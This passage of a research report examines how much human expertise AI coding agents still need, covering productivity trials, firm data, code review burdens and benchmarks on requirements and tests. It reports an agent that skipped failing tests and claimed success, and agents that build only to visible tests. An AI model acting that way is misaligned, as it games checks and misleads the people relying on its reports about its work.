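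The second job was a profile page for the people who write the platform's tutorials. The agent built the public page in about 30 minutes. For the private page where authors edit their details, the developer described only what authors should be able to do. The result worked on the surface, but the developer found about a dozen problems in roughly 2,000 lines:

- The agent had replaced an old data field but missed about a fifth of the places that used it.
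- It accepted links containing code that could run in a visitor's browser, which is a security hole.
- It left out a check that no two authors share a name, although the request had explicitly asked for one. Old records with blank names would have broken the check, so the agent skipped the relevant tests and reported success.

The developer then described all the problems and their fixes in one message of 500 to 750 words, but the agent fixed almost none of the problems properly. The developer undid the work, then went through the problems one at a time and told the agent exactly what to do. This time it did well. The feature took two full days, compared with an estimated week by hand.

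The third job was to keep a row of tabs at the top of the page while the content scrolled. The agent tried two designs, but neither could work with the way the page was built. The developer then told it to use a shared piece of code that lets separate parts of a page exchange data, and the agent finished in minutes. The developer knew to suggest this only after years of using the same web framework.

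The last was a new layout for the platform's catalogue, which had to show three collections of material on one page. The server supplied only two, so the agent wrote code that could handle only two and removed the third from the page. The developer had to tell it to extend the server instead. The first page took a full day of back and forth, but the agent then used it as a model to adapt five similar pages in 30 minutes.

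On the delegation scale described earlier, the agent kept failing at L2, where the user describes the behaviour, and succeeding at L1, where the user says how to get it. It was still a great help to someone who could work at L1, where the developer estimates that it was 10 to 100 times as fast.

This is one person's account, and nobody measured the time savings. The author picked the examples to counter exaggerated claims about agents, so failures are probably more common among them than in an average month of work. Claude Opus 4.5 is also about a year old, and its time horizon was less than half that of the model that replaced it a few months later.

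### What vendors say about newer models

Cognition, whose Devin agent runs on Anthropic's models, describes progress on some of the same weaknesses in *Working at the frontier* (2026). The article, a customer profile on Anthropic's own site, is marketing, and both companies profit if readers believe it.

In the article, Silas Alberti, who leads research at Cognition, says that earlier models could stay on task for a few minutes to perhaps an hour. One completed a database migration but introduced several subtle bugs. When earlier models investigated a failure in a live system, they tended to report the first plausible cause and stop looking, so engineers learned to ignore them.

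Alberti says that Claude Fable 5 was the first model to use Cognition's in-house debugging tools properly. Before starting a migration that earlier models had failed at, it listed what had to stay the same, then kept to that list. When it investigated failures, it found the underlying cause and noted what was still uncertain. Alberti left it running overnight on some tasks and found it had worked for eight hours and made real progress.

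The account of earlier models' mistakes is more credible than the account of the overnight runs, because it matches what independent developers report and a vendor gains less from admitting mistakes. Eight hours is how long the agent ran, so it can't be compared with a time horizon, and "real progress" may still be far from a finished change. The article doesn't report how many such runs failed, how much of the code Cognition kept, or how long its engineers spent checking it.

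## How much human work remains when teams use agents?

Agents now do much of the coding, but people still decide what to build, review the changes and release them, and reviewing has become harder. At 718 firms, adopting agents raised the number of pull requests by 23% without a clear rise in finished work. Nobody has a reliable recent figure for how much time agents save experienced developers. An experiment in early 2025 found that AI tools slowed them down, and a follow-up experiment had problems because many developers didn't want to work without AI.

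### The 2025 trial that found a slowdown

From February to June 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced developers completed 246 real tasks on open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*).

The developers described each task before a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on it. Other studies had counted commits or lines of code, which can rise when AI writes longer code or people split their work into smaller pieces. Defining the tasks in advance largely avoided that problem.

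Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after finishing they still believed it had saved them 20%. Economists had predicted a saving of 39%, and machine-learning experts 38%. Developers' own estimates of the time they save, like those from the learning platform described earlier, therefore need an independent check.

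In screen recordings of 74 tasks, developers using AI spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up than they did without it, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking the results. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to the code they did accept. AI slowed them down more on tasks they knew well.

These results are out of date, since the developers mostly used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and METR's time horizons have since grown roughly tenfold a year. The trial also tested AI where it could help least, because the developers already knew the code well. Becker and colleagues expected better results on new projects or unfamiliar code.

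The trial counted only the time of the developer who made each change, including time spent on corrections after review. It didn't count the reviewing colleague's time, so even a large time saving in such a trial could leave out some of the human work.

### Why the follow-up couldn't settle the question

METR started a second experiment in August 2025, with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In February 2026, METR (2026) published estimates for two groups:

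| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 10 from the first trial | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more |
| 47 new recruits | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more |

Both intervals include zero, but METR's main concern was that some developers and tasks were missing from the study. Some developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without.

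Suppose a developer has ten one-hour tasks, and an agent would halve the time on four of them and make no difference to the other six. Using the agent would save 20% of the total time. If the developer keeps those four tasks out of the experiment, the measured saving will be zero.

Lower pay probably made this worse. METR had cut its rate from $150 to $50 an hour, so developers had less reason to work without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks that had to be done without it. Measuring time had also become harder, because some developers ran several agents at once or worked on something else while an agent was running.

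METR thinks developers saved more time in early 2026 than a year earlier, and that its estimates are probably too low. It says its data are only very weak evidence of how much more time they saved.

A reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), supports the idea that the missing tasks mattered. It estimates a 6% speedup overall, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The developer who gained the most was 25% faster. If developers can partly predict where AI helps, the tasks they held back would probably have shown larger gains, but the reanalysis can't confirm this because those tasks never entered the experiment.

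### More code, little more finished work

Company records avoid the problem of volunteers who refuse to work without AI. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) analysed about 300 million work events at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026. The data come from Jellyfish, whose software tracks the work of engineering teams, and include code changes, calendar entries and updates to task lists.

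The firms adopted AI tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare adopters with firms that had not yet adopted them. As a hypothetical example, one firm adopts agents and goes from 100 pull requests a month to 130, while a similar firm without agents goes from 100 to 107. Chen and Stratton would attribute the difference of 23 pull requests a month to agents, because the first firm's total would probably have risen by about 7 anyway.

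These are the estimated effects of adopting assistants, which only suggest code or answer questions, and of adopting agents:

| Measure | Assistants | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | +12% | +30% |
| Commits | +9% | +20% |
| Pull requests | +5% | +23% |
| Tasks and projects finished | No clear change | No clear change |

All three increases in coding from agents are statistically significant, but for assistants only the increase in commits is. Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting the task-list entries that firms' teams close once the code is in use, as well as larger entries for whole features or projects. Both counts rose slightly after firms adopted agents, but the rise could be due to chance. The data rule out an increase of more than 12%.

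Bigger tasks could have hidden some of the gain, so Chen and Stratton predicted how long each task would take an engineer. They found no change in the average predicted time.

They attribute the gap to code review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and involved more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. There is also little sign that firms were producing the same software with many fewer people. The estimates rule out a fall of more than 2.9% in total staff, although engineering jobs could have fallen by up to 13.8%.

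The comparison is reliable only if adopters and non-adopters would otherwise have followed similar paths. Chen and Stratton argue that the timing of adoption often depended on security checks and legal approval, which have little to do with how fast a firm is growing. The estimates also average over everyone at a firm, including people who hardly used the tools, so the effect on regular users is probably larger.

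Chen and Stratton revised the paper in November. The new version covers 655 firms through August 2026, according to Woodruff's *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026). Woodruff sees it as further support for the view that agents produce code faster than developers can read it.

### From commits to releases

A second large study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), found much bigger gains in coding, but they also shrank at later stages of the work. It combined public GitHub records with Microsoft's data on who used which tools, covering more than 100,000 developers. Each developer who adopted a tool was matched with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people used AI.

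Autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types, raised commits by about 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total increase to 140%, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180%. But the further a measure is from writing code, the less it grew:

| Measure | Level with all the tools, compared with none |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
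| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The 30% increase in releases may understate what the newest agents contribute. Autocomplete accounts for 10 points of the increase and agents working alongside developers for the other 20, so none of it is attributed to agents that work on their own.

LeadDev's *AI isn’t making developers more productive* (2026) reports that agents working alongside developers increased the amount of code by 741% and the number of releases by 20%. The headline goes too far, since more code isn't a goal in itself and 20% more releases is a real gain if each release is as useful as before.

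Usefulness is harder to measure. Demirer and colleagues found that more new apps appeared in app stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. This is weak evidence about established software, which already has users.

Commits rose 180% in this study but 20% in Chen and Stratton's. One likely reason is that Demirer and colleagues followed individuals who had started using the tools, while Chen and Stratton averaged over whole firms. The larger figure may also be inflated if people take up an agent just as they start a busy project. Demirer and colleagues matched developers on their activity over the previous 12 weeks, and adopters showed no unusual growth beforehand, but this can't rule out a project about to begin.

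Some of the extra output may also come from longer hours. Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time* describes a report by Multitudes, a company that helps firms track engineering work, on more than 500 developers. They merged 27.2% more pull requests, but also made 19.6% more commits outside normal working hours. If their commits during normal hours rose just as much, the share of work done outside those hours didn't change.

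### How faster coding can leave a team no faster

Suppose a change to the web shop takes ten hours of work, four of them coding (40%), two reviewing, and four on everything else, such as deciding what to build and releasing it. An agent makes coding three times as fast, but review takes a quarter longer because the reviewer has more code to read and nobody to explain it:

| | Before | With an agent |
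|---|---|---|
| Coding | 4 h | 1 h 20 min |
| Review | 2 h | 2 h 30 min |
| Everything else | 4 h | 4 h |
| **Total** | **10 h** | **7 h 50 min** |

The saving is 22%, although coding takes a third of the time it did. In general:

share of time saved = c × (1 − 1/s) − r × g

Here c is the share of the work that is coding, s is how many times faster coding becomes, r is the share that is review, and g is the fraction by which review grows. In the example, the saving is 0.4 × ⅔ − 0.2 × ¼, or 21.7%. Even if coding took no time, the saving would be only 35%.

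Saving hours doesn't guarantee more finished work. Suppose the shop's team has 200 working hours a week and makes 20 such changes, with senior engineers spending 40 hours on review. If those 40 hours stay fixed and each review now takes two and a half hours instead of two, the team can finish only 16 changes a week, down from 20. The other developers will probably use their spare time to open more pull requests, which then wait for review.

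If the team instead moves people from coding to review as needed, it can finish about 25 changes a week with the same agent. Coding would fall from 80 hours to 34, and review would rise from 40 to 64.

Demirer and colleagues estimate how far human work limits the gains from AI. Their model combines the output of each stage with the human effort that the next stage needs. They put the elasticity of substitution between the two at 0.25, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. If both count equally, an illustrative assumption, a single stage works like this:

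output = (½ × a⁻³ + ½ × h⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here a is the amount of code coming in and h is the human effort at the next stage, both set to 1 before AI. The exponent −3 comes from the elasticity, since (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25 = −3. If human effort stays at 1, doubling the code raises output by 21%, tripling it raises output by 24%, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

### What makes an AI-written change costly to review

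Reviewers seem to mind missing explanations more than AI authorship itself. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays the Review Cost?*, surveyed 239 people from 31 countries who review code, about half of whom had reviewed more than 40 AI-written pull requests. They asked what would make reviewers postpone or skip such a change:

| Reason to postpone or skip the review | Chosen by |
|---|---|
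| Vague or generic AI-written description | 64.9% |
| Very large change, not split into parts | 51.0% |
| New behaviour without tests | 51.0% |
| Unfamiliar code with no context or reasons | 46.4% |
| Failing checks that nobody has tried to fix | 39.7% |
| Author hasn't answered earlier comments | 33.9% |

Reviewers of AI-written changes have to do work that a careful author would already have done. A human author usually knows why they wrote a change the way they did and can explain it in a minute. When nobody knows, the reviewer has to work out the reason from the code. In written answers, reviewers said they now run AI-written changes themselves, inspect the tests and ask who will maintain the code.

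The survey also asked whether reviewers would accept a change without further explanation if it had passed all the automatic checks. These are the shares who said they were likely or very likely to:

| Kind of change | Written by a person | Written by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Small, low-risk cleanup | 86% | 74% |
| Documentation | 85% | 67% |
| Tests for existing behaviour | 79% | 62% |
| Refactoring | 52% | 20% |
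| Performance | 23% | 12% |
| Complex new feature | 12% | 8% |
| Security-sensitive code | 8% | 5% |

The largest drop is for refactoring, where tests can miss a change in behaviour. Reviewers' extra caution fits the earlier finding that agents' refactorings contained breaking changes more often than people's. For new features and security, few reviewers would accept anyone's work without an explanation, so the number could not drop much.

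These differences probably overstate the effect of AI authorship. Respondents always answered about human changes first, and the question about AI changes asked specifically about a human explanation. The researchers also emailed thousands of developers to get 239 responses, and people with bad experiences may have been more likely to reply.

Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, found many of the same problems inside a large software company. They interviewed 24 developers, then received 2,590 survey responses in July and August 2026. The survey asked how often certain problems came up compared with the time before AI-assisted coding:

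| Problem | More often now | Less often now |
|---|---|---|
| The change was too large | 60% | 13% |
| The author couldn't explain or justify a change | 49% | 26% |
| The review was less thorough than the reviewer wanted | 47% | 19% |
| The code was wrong in a subtle way | 40% | 26% |
| Nothing showed that the author had tested it enough | 34% | 34% |
| The description lacked necessary context | 20% | 47% |

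The last row seems to conflict with the other survey, where a vague description was the most common reason for putting off a review. The two groups may see different work, since colleagues at one company share more context than strangers on an open-source project. Agents are also good at describing what a change does, which can improve the description even when the author can't say why the change is needed.

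Some developers had become go-betweens who passed a reviewer's comments to an agent and sent back the result. One reviewer interviewed spent time trying to coach an agent through a developer, and the agent still couldn't do the job properly. The reviewer was in effect supplying the expert guidance the agent needed, but this would be recorded as an ordinary review.

Reviewers can use AI too, but this hasn't removed the problem of keeping up with the volume of code. At the company that Newman and colleagues studied, 82% of respondents had used AI to review code, and most of those asked said it had made their reviews better and faster. Yet those who had used it reported slightly more difficulty keeping up than those who hadn't. Developers with the most to review may be the most likely to turn to AI, so this doesn't show that AI made keeping up harder.

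Awan (2026) compared 669 developers in open-source projects that had adopted agents with 228 in projects that showed no sign of them. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive in both groups. Developers in the second group may have used AI without leaving a trace, which would hide some of its effect. Even so, the result is a reason not to blame agents for every hurried review. It also differs from the findings of Chen and Stratton, who found slower reviews inside companies.

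### Have firms just not reorganised yet?

A more hopeful explanation is that firms have added agents to a way of working designed for people who write code slowly. Jellyfish, commenting on an early version of Chen and Stratton's paper, suggests it may be too soon to see an effect on finished work. Many firms were still learning to use the tools and kept them to low-risk jobs, such as clearing old bugs. Developers may also have spent the time they saved on testing or tidying code, which wouldn't show up as new features. Jellyfish sells software for tracking the results of AI adoption, so it benefits if customers keep trying AI tools, but its explanations are plausible.

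The web shop example supports part of this argument, since the same agent slowed the team down or sped it up depending on whether people moved into review. A firm in its first months with agents has probably not made that change yet.

Anthropic is a useful test because it makes Claude Code and has had longer than most firms to adapt to it. It reports that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Starting from that figure, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that coding agents alone have more than doubled the total output of Anthropic's researchers, but others at METR disagree. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before agents. That is doubtful because Demirer and colleagues found 17 times as many lines but only 1.3 times as many releases.

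Even if Kwa is right, Anthropic still has a bottleneck. In a June 2026 talk reported by the publisher O'Reilly, Fiona Fung, an engineering director for Claude Code, said that writing code, writing tests and refactoring rarely slow the team down any more, but verification, code review and security now do.

Some firms want to stop reviewing code by hand altogether. Newman and colleagues quote StrongDM's instructions to its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Ending human review would remove the review queue, but faults that reviewers now catch would reach users unless something else caught them. In open-source projects, agents' merged changes already needed follow-up fixes slightly more often than people's did.

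Reorganising can't explain all of Chen and Stratton's results, because a larger share of changes also needed revision. If more changes need revision because the code is worse, better models should help, and many of the firms' records predate the strongest current agents. The researchers interviewed for MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* also expect improved AI to ease the bottlenecks. If the cause is developers submitting code they haven't read, a better model may help less, because its mistakes will be rarer but harder to spot.

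The developers Newman and colleagues surveyed favoured giving people time and resources for review, and having each change's author check the agent's work before anyone else sees it. This check still takes time, but the author knows what they asked for and can often find in five minutes a misunderstanding that would take a reviewer half an hour to work out from the code.

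## What kind of help do agents need from engineers who know the code?

The most useful help is a clear statement of the rules a change must follow, ideally with tests the agent can run. In an October 2026 benchmark, eight models completed 74% of tasks on average when the request listed every requirement, but only 15% when it left most of them out. Telling the agents afterwards what had gone wrong raised the 15% to 43%. General background files about a project made little measurable difference. Someone who understands the business can often supply the rules without reading the code, but a few important facts are known only to people who have worked on the software.

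### What users add after the first request

Tencent's records show what users supply when an agent's first answer isn't enough. For *FEATUREARC*, Wang and colleagues had language models sort the first follow-up by type in the 43.5% of coding episodes that had one. The examples in this table are invented:

| First follow-up | Share | Example from the web shop | What the user has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
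| Added constraint | 30.1% | "Leave old invoices alone", or "Call the existing tax function" | The goal for the first, the code for the second |
| Clarification | 19.7% | "I meant tax on the total, not on each item" | The goal |
| Extension | 17.9% | "Show the tax on refund receipts too" | The goal |

Clarifications and extensions, which together made up 37.6% of first follow-ups, usually require knowledge only of the goal. Constraints can require knowledge of the goal or of the code, and Tencent's figures don't separate the two. The figures also don't measure how often agents succeeded alone, because a user who sent no follow-up may have been satisfied, given up or finished the job by hand.

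Agents could have worked out some of this for themselves. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 real sessions from the public SWE-chat dataset. In 56% of them, the first request left out something that later proved necessary. Of the useful requirements that users added later, an agent could have inferred 52% from the project itself, so more thorough agents should need less of that help. The other 48% had to come from a person.

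### Rules help more than symptoms

Liu and colleagues also built TiGanEval, a benchmark that compares telling an agent the requirements at the start with reporting problems to it after each attempt. It has 40 software tasks and 24 research tasks, such as running a machine-learning experiment. Each task has five requirements, all of which the agent could discover by reading the project's code and records or by running the code.

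In the main test, a language model plays a user who only partly understands the problem. The user's first request covers none of the five requirements in 39% of tasks, and it never covers more than two. If the agent's work fails, the user reports one visible consequence, such as a customer charged twice, and the agent tries again. The agent can submit up to four times. In the comparison test, the request includes all five requirements and the agent submits once.

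| Model | Incomplete request, first submission | Incomplete request, up to four submissions | Complete request, one submission |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-v2.6-Pro | 28.1% | 62.5% | 81.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 25.0% | 60.9% | 81.3% |
| Kimi K3 | 21.9% | 59.4% | 75.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10.9% | 29.7% | 64.1% |
| **Average of the eight strongest models** | **15.4%** | **42.6%** | **74.0%** |

Reporting problems to the agents nearly tripled their success rate, but three rounds of reports still helped less than a single request that stated every requirement from the start. Agents fixed 45% of the reported problems in their next submission and another 15% in the one after, but did not fix the other 40% in either. The same models were mostly able to write the code for that last group, since they met 84% of those requirements when the initial request stated them.

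The most common mistake was to fix the case the user reported and leave the underlying rule broken. In the web shop, a user might report that a refund for three items is a cent too high. An agent could correct three-item refunds and leave the same error in larger ones. A better instruction would be "A full refund must always equal what the customer paid", which an accountant who has never seen the code could write.

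A user's confident but wrong explanation can do harm. In 10 of the 100 failed runs that Liu and colleagues examined, the main fault was that the agent followed the user's mistaken belief although the project's records contradicted it. A user who doesn't know the cause of a problem should probably describe the problem and leave the diagnosis to the agent.

The simulated user makes the test less realistic, and the models are not the strongest of late 2026. The research tasks also lower the averages. With a complete request, the eight models completed 89% of the software tasks but only 49% of the research tasks.

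### What else is known about feedback

Feng and colleagues' Tencent study also found that failure reports raised success, but agents used 47% more tokens per run when they received the reports. The benefit varied widely, with Grok 4.6 gaining 26 points and Hy3 only three.

In 75% of the failed runs that Feng and colleagues studied, the agent had either not checked what the user would actually do or had checked a stand-in for it. One agent, for example, tested an internal function successfully while the live service kept its old behaviour. A report that gives exact steps for reproducing the problem might therefore help more than one that names the broken component, but the study didn't compare the two.

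Agents can get some feedback, such as error messages, without an engineer's help. *SWE-Bench 5G* (2026) tested agents on telecom software with and without error messages from failed attempts. Without them, Qwen3.5-Flash produced a patch that could be applied to the code in 34% of tasks. With the error messages and up to five turns, it did so in 57%, but it still fixed only 10% of the bugs.

Weaker models sometimes fail to use feedback. On small programming problems in *Seq@K* (2026), 48% of Qwen3 Coder Flash's revised attempts were identical to the failed attempt before them. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash never resubmitted the same code, so results from weaker models may understate how much feedback helps stronger ones.

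### Context files

An engineer who keeps giving agents the same facts could write them down once in a context file. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this works, using 300 tasks from SWE-bench and 138 new ones from 12 lesser-known Python projects whose developers had already written context files.

Four combinations of harness and model attempted each task once under each condition: with no context file, with one that an agent had generated and, for the new tasks, with the developers' own. The strongest models were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. These are the average differences from having no file:

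| Context file | Tasks | Change in success | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by an agent | SWE-bench | 0.5 points lower | 20% higher |
| Written by an agent | New tasks | 2 points lower | 23% higher |
| Written by developers | New tasks | 2.4 points higher | Up to 19% higher |

All three changes in success could be due to chance, but the developers' files did significantly better than the generated ones. That is a reason not to let an agent write the file unsupervised.

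The files failed even though agents paid attention to them. Agents used uv, a tool that manages Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains much of the extra cost. Most of the files included an overview of the codebase, but these overviews didn't help agents find the right files sooner.

The experiment had little chance of showing what context files might do best. For the new tasks, an agent had rewritten each request as a detailed specification, so the context file had fewer gaps to fill. Success was also judged by tests, which would not detect a missing changelog entry like the one in the Jinja case described earlier. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting these files to instructions that agents need and can't find elsewhere in the project, such as unusual conventions.

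A later experiment with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5, *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026), found no detectable benefit from context files either. It covered only 17 tasks from three projects, so it could easily have missed a 10-point improvement. It also used the projects' existing files, so it doesn't show whether agents would benefit from facts they can't infer, which an insider could provide.

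Advice on how to write the files has even less support. Engineers are often advised to keep them under about 300 lines, but *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) notes that nobody had tested such advice by changing one feature of a file at a time. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) suggests that a short, specific command can be worth including because it spares the agent failed attempts. An example for the web shop would be "run the tests with this command, because the usual one skips billing."

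### Specifications that the agent can run

An agent can read a rule in a context file and still break it without noticing. An executable specification turns the rule into a program that reports an error when the code breaks the rule. For example, the shop's rule that invoices and refunds must share one tax calculation could become a check that fails unless both files call the same function.

*CodeSpec*, by Wang and colleagues at Beihang University and the University of Hong Kong, has the agent write such checks before it writes a feature. The agent splits the request into smaller requirements. For each one, it traces which parts of the codebase have to work together and cites evidence from the code for every link. It then writes architecture checks, which test whether the necessary parts exist, connect and pass data to each other, and behaviour checks, which run the code and examine its results.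 The agent keeps editing until every check passes or it runs out of turns.

These are the results on the 200 tasks in FeatureBench, all with DeepSeek-V4-Pro:

| Method | Hidden tests passed | Tasks completed | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 41.1% | 23 | $0.10 |
| mini-SWE-agent | 43.4% | 25 | $0.09 |
| RTADev, which plans the design in text | 46.1% | 26 | $0.15 |
| CodeSpec | 49.9% | 28 | $0.16 |

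The gain is modest and inconsistent. On 100 FeatureBench tasks, mini-SWE-agent completed 24 and CodeSpec completed 17, although CodeSpec passed more of the individual tests.

Turning the design into executable checks seems to help most with long requests. On tasks with descriptions of 3,000 to 5,000 words, agents passed 72% of the tests when given executable checks and 44% when given the same kind of design as text. The comparison split only 30 tasks by length, so each group was small. In a task to add a tracing feature to the machine-learning tool MLflow, agents with text designs identified the main parts but left out a necessary link between two modules, the kind of omission an architecture check can catch.

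No engineer wrote these specifications. CodeSpec therefore shows that runnable checks can help an agent keep to its own design, but wrong code will pass a check based on a misunderstanding. An engineer could improve the method by correcting the checks or adding one for a rule the agent missed, but Wang and colleagues didn't test this.

### Tests written before the code

Tests written by people who know the right answer seem to help much more. GPT-5.1-Codex's success rate roughly tripled when it could see FeatureBench's hidden tests, a far larger gain than CodeSpec's. The comparison is loose because the models and tasks differ, but an agent can't learn anything new about what the developers want from checks it writes itself.

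*TDFlow* (2025) describes a system in which people write tests and agents write code to pass them. On SWE-bench, the system gives agents the developers' tests, which the benchmark normally hides. In a live project, someone has to write those tests before the fix exists, which is harder. For example, an accountant could specify that a full refund must equal the original charge, and an engineer who knows how the shop rounds tax could add that the test needs an order of at least three items.

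An agent can also end up working only to pass the tests it can see, as Claude sometimes did on SkyWalking. *Building to the Test* (2026) warns in its subtitle that agents "deliver what you check, not what you requested". A team can reduce this risk by hiding a few tests from the agent, as Epoch AI did in MirrorCode.

### Approving a plan before any code

A mistake in an agent's approach takes much less work to correct in plan mode, before the agent has edited any code. If the plan for the tax bug lists only the invoice file, an engineer who knows about refunds can add the missing file in one sentence.

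Planning doesn't seem to help much without that engineer. Liu and colleagues had three models plan before working from the incomplete requests. Kimi K3's success rate fell from 21.9% to 17.2% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's from 25.0% to 21.9%, while GPT-5.6 Luna's stayed at 3.1%. The drops were only three and two tasks, respectively, so they could be due to chance. The agents often stopped exploring too early and then carried out a plan that covered only part of the job.

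Nobody in that experiment read the plans, and no published experiment seems to measure what happens when an expert corrects them. The evidence for having a person approve plans comes from practitioners, such as the SkyWalking maintainer. The practice makes sense, but nobody can say how many faults it prevents or how much of an engineer's time it saves.

### Review by a second agent

A second agent can review the first one's work and may notice faults the first missed. Here too, the best evidence on existing software comes from practitioners' accounts, such as the one from SkyWalking, where other models checked Claude's work.

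*An Empirical Study of Coordination Mode as the First-Class Citizen* (2026) comes closest to a controlled test, though its agents built programs from scratch. An automatic evaluator ran each program and reported which requirements it failed, and the agents then made repairs, for three rounds in total. The programs generally improved, but some repairs broke features that had worked. In one messaging program, the third round fixed profile editing but broke user search and message sending, and the score fell from 80.9 to 66.0. The evaluator had a list of requirements to check, which a reviewer in a live project often lacks.

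*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that agents can now replace human reviewers. It cites the rapid rise in SWE-bench scores as part of its evidence, but those scores measure how often agents write patches that pass tests, not how often they find faults in patches that already pass.

A second agent is most likely to help with mistakes that are visible in the code, such as the shop's forgotten refund file. It will have no more access to unwritten rules than the first agent did. If both use the same model, they may also misread the request in the same way.

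### Does the helper have to know the code?

Knowing the task seems to matter more than being a programmer. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. Claude read the transcripts and rated each user's expertise at the task in hand. A session counted as a verified success only if there was firm evidence, such as passing tests.

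Users whom Claude rated as novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, compared with 28–33% for users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices still reached verified success 4% of the time and experts 15%. Novices abandoned 19% of these sessions without producing any code, while other users abandoned 5–7%.

Profession made less difference. In sessions that changed code, people in software jobs had verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other jobs. Anthropic counts an accountant who has never used Python as an expert on a reconciliation script if the accountant knows exactly which rules the script must enforce. This fits the TiGanEval results, where stating the rules made a large difference.

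The study is observational, and its measure of expertise is partly circular. Claude rated expertise using signs such as whether the user corrected Claude or Claude corrected the user, so a user could seem more expert because the session went well. The ratings also don't separate knowledge of the subject from knowledge of a particular codebase.

Cynthia, Das and Roy (2026), in *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?*, looked more directly at people who know a project. They compared 390 core developers, who had done the largest shares of their projects' work, with 1,311 peripheral ones. The data cover 9,427 agent pull requests up to August 2025:

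| | Core developers | Peripheral developers |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests accepted | 72.8% | 72.3% |
| Accepted changes that reached the main branch | 85.8% | 77.8% |
| Accepted changes that a developer had edited | 28.3% | 23.5% |
| Accepted changes merged without automatic checks | 11.2% | 19.1% |

Acceptance rates were almost identical for core and peripheral developers, but core developers more often corrected the agent's work and less often merged it unchecked. In one case, a peripheral developer told Copilot several times that the tests were failing, and eventually merged the change with two checks still failing. In another, a core developer corrected the formatting of Copilot's working fix, tidied its tests and merged it once every check had passed.

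Knowledge of the code may not be the only cause of these differences. Core developers gave agents more documentation and testing work and fewer bug fixes, and some of the peripheral developers' projects may not have had automatic checks. The study also didn't measure whether the merged changes worked.

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) suggests why inexperienced users may struggle later. In its experiment, 54 computer science students built a small game website, some with an agent and others with a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. With the agent, students who knew little about web programming produced code as accurate as that of more skilled students, but they understood it less well. On average, agent users also understood their code less well than chatbot users did. Someone who doesn't understand the code can still report a fault, but will find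 it harder to explain the cause.

The website was new and the agent used GPT-4.1, an old model, so the result is weak evidence of how much help agents need on a mature system. METR compared maintainers with contractors new to the code, but nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with both groups using the same agent. Doing so would show how much knowing the code still helps.

### One request, with and without an insider's facts

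Liu and colleagues illustrate their benchmark with payments that time out. In the web shop, the ticket might be:

> Checkout sometimes times out when customers pay. Please retry the payment automatically.

An engineer who knows the shop could add a few sentences:

> When a payment times out, the bank has usually taken the money and only its reply got lost. Phone orders have their own payment file, with the same problem. Finance counts every row in the payments table as a sale, using a spreadsheet outside this repository. The bank's test server never times out, so test with a fake bank that takes the money and drops the reply. If you can't tell whether a customer has paid, mark the order "pending" and don't charge again. Support checks those orders every morning.

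Each added fact prevents a different failure:

| Added fact | Failure it prevents | Could the agent find it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| The bank has usually taken the money | The retry charges customers twice | Yes, if the payment records show it |
| Phone orders have their own file | Only web orders get the fix | Yes, by searching the code |
| Finance counts every row as a sale | The agent adds a row for each attempt, and the accounts show too many sales | No |
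| The test server never times out | The tests pass without ever trying a timeout | Perhaps, by experimenting |
| Support checks pending orders | The agent invents its own rule for uncertain payments, such as cancelling them | No |

A thorough agent might discover the first two facts, but an engineer can write them down in seconds, and an agent that missed the first could cost customers money. The agent couldn't find out by searching how finance uses the table or what support does each morning. The engineer doesn't need to know how to write the fix, and finance and support staff could supply those two facts themselves.

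The fact about the test server also suggests a test. The fake bank accepts one payment but drops its reply, and the test counts the charges. Code that simply retries would charge twice and fail the test.

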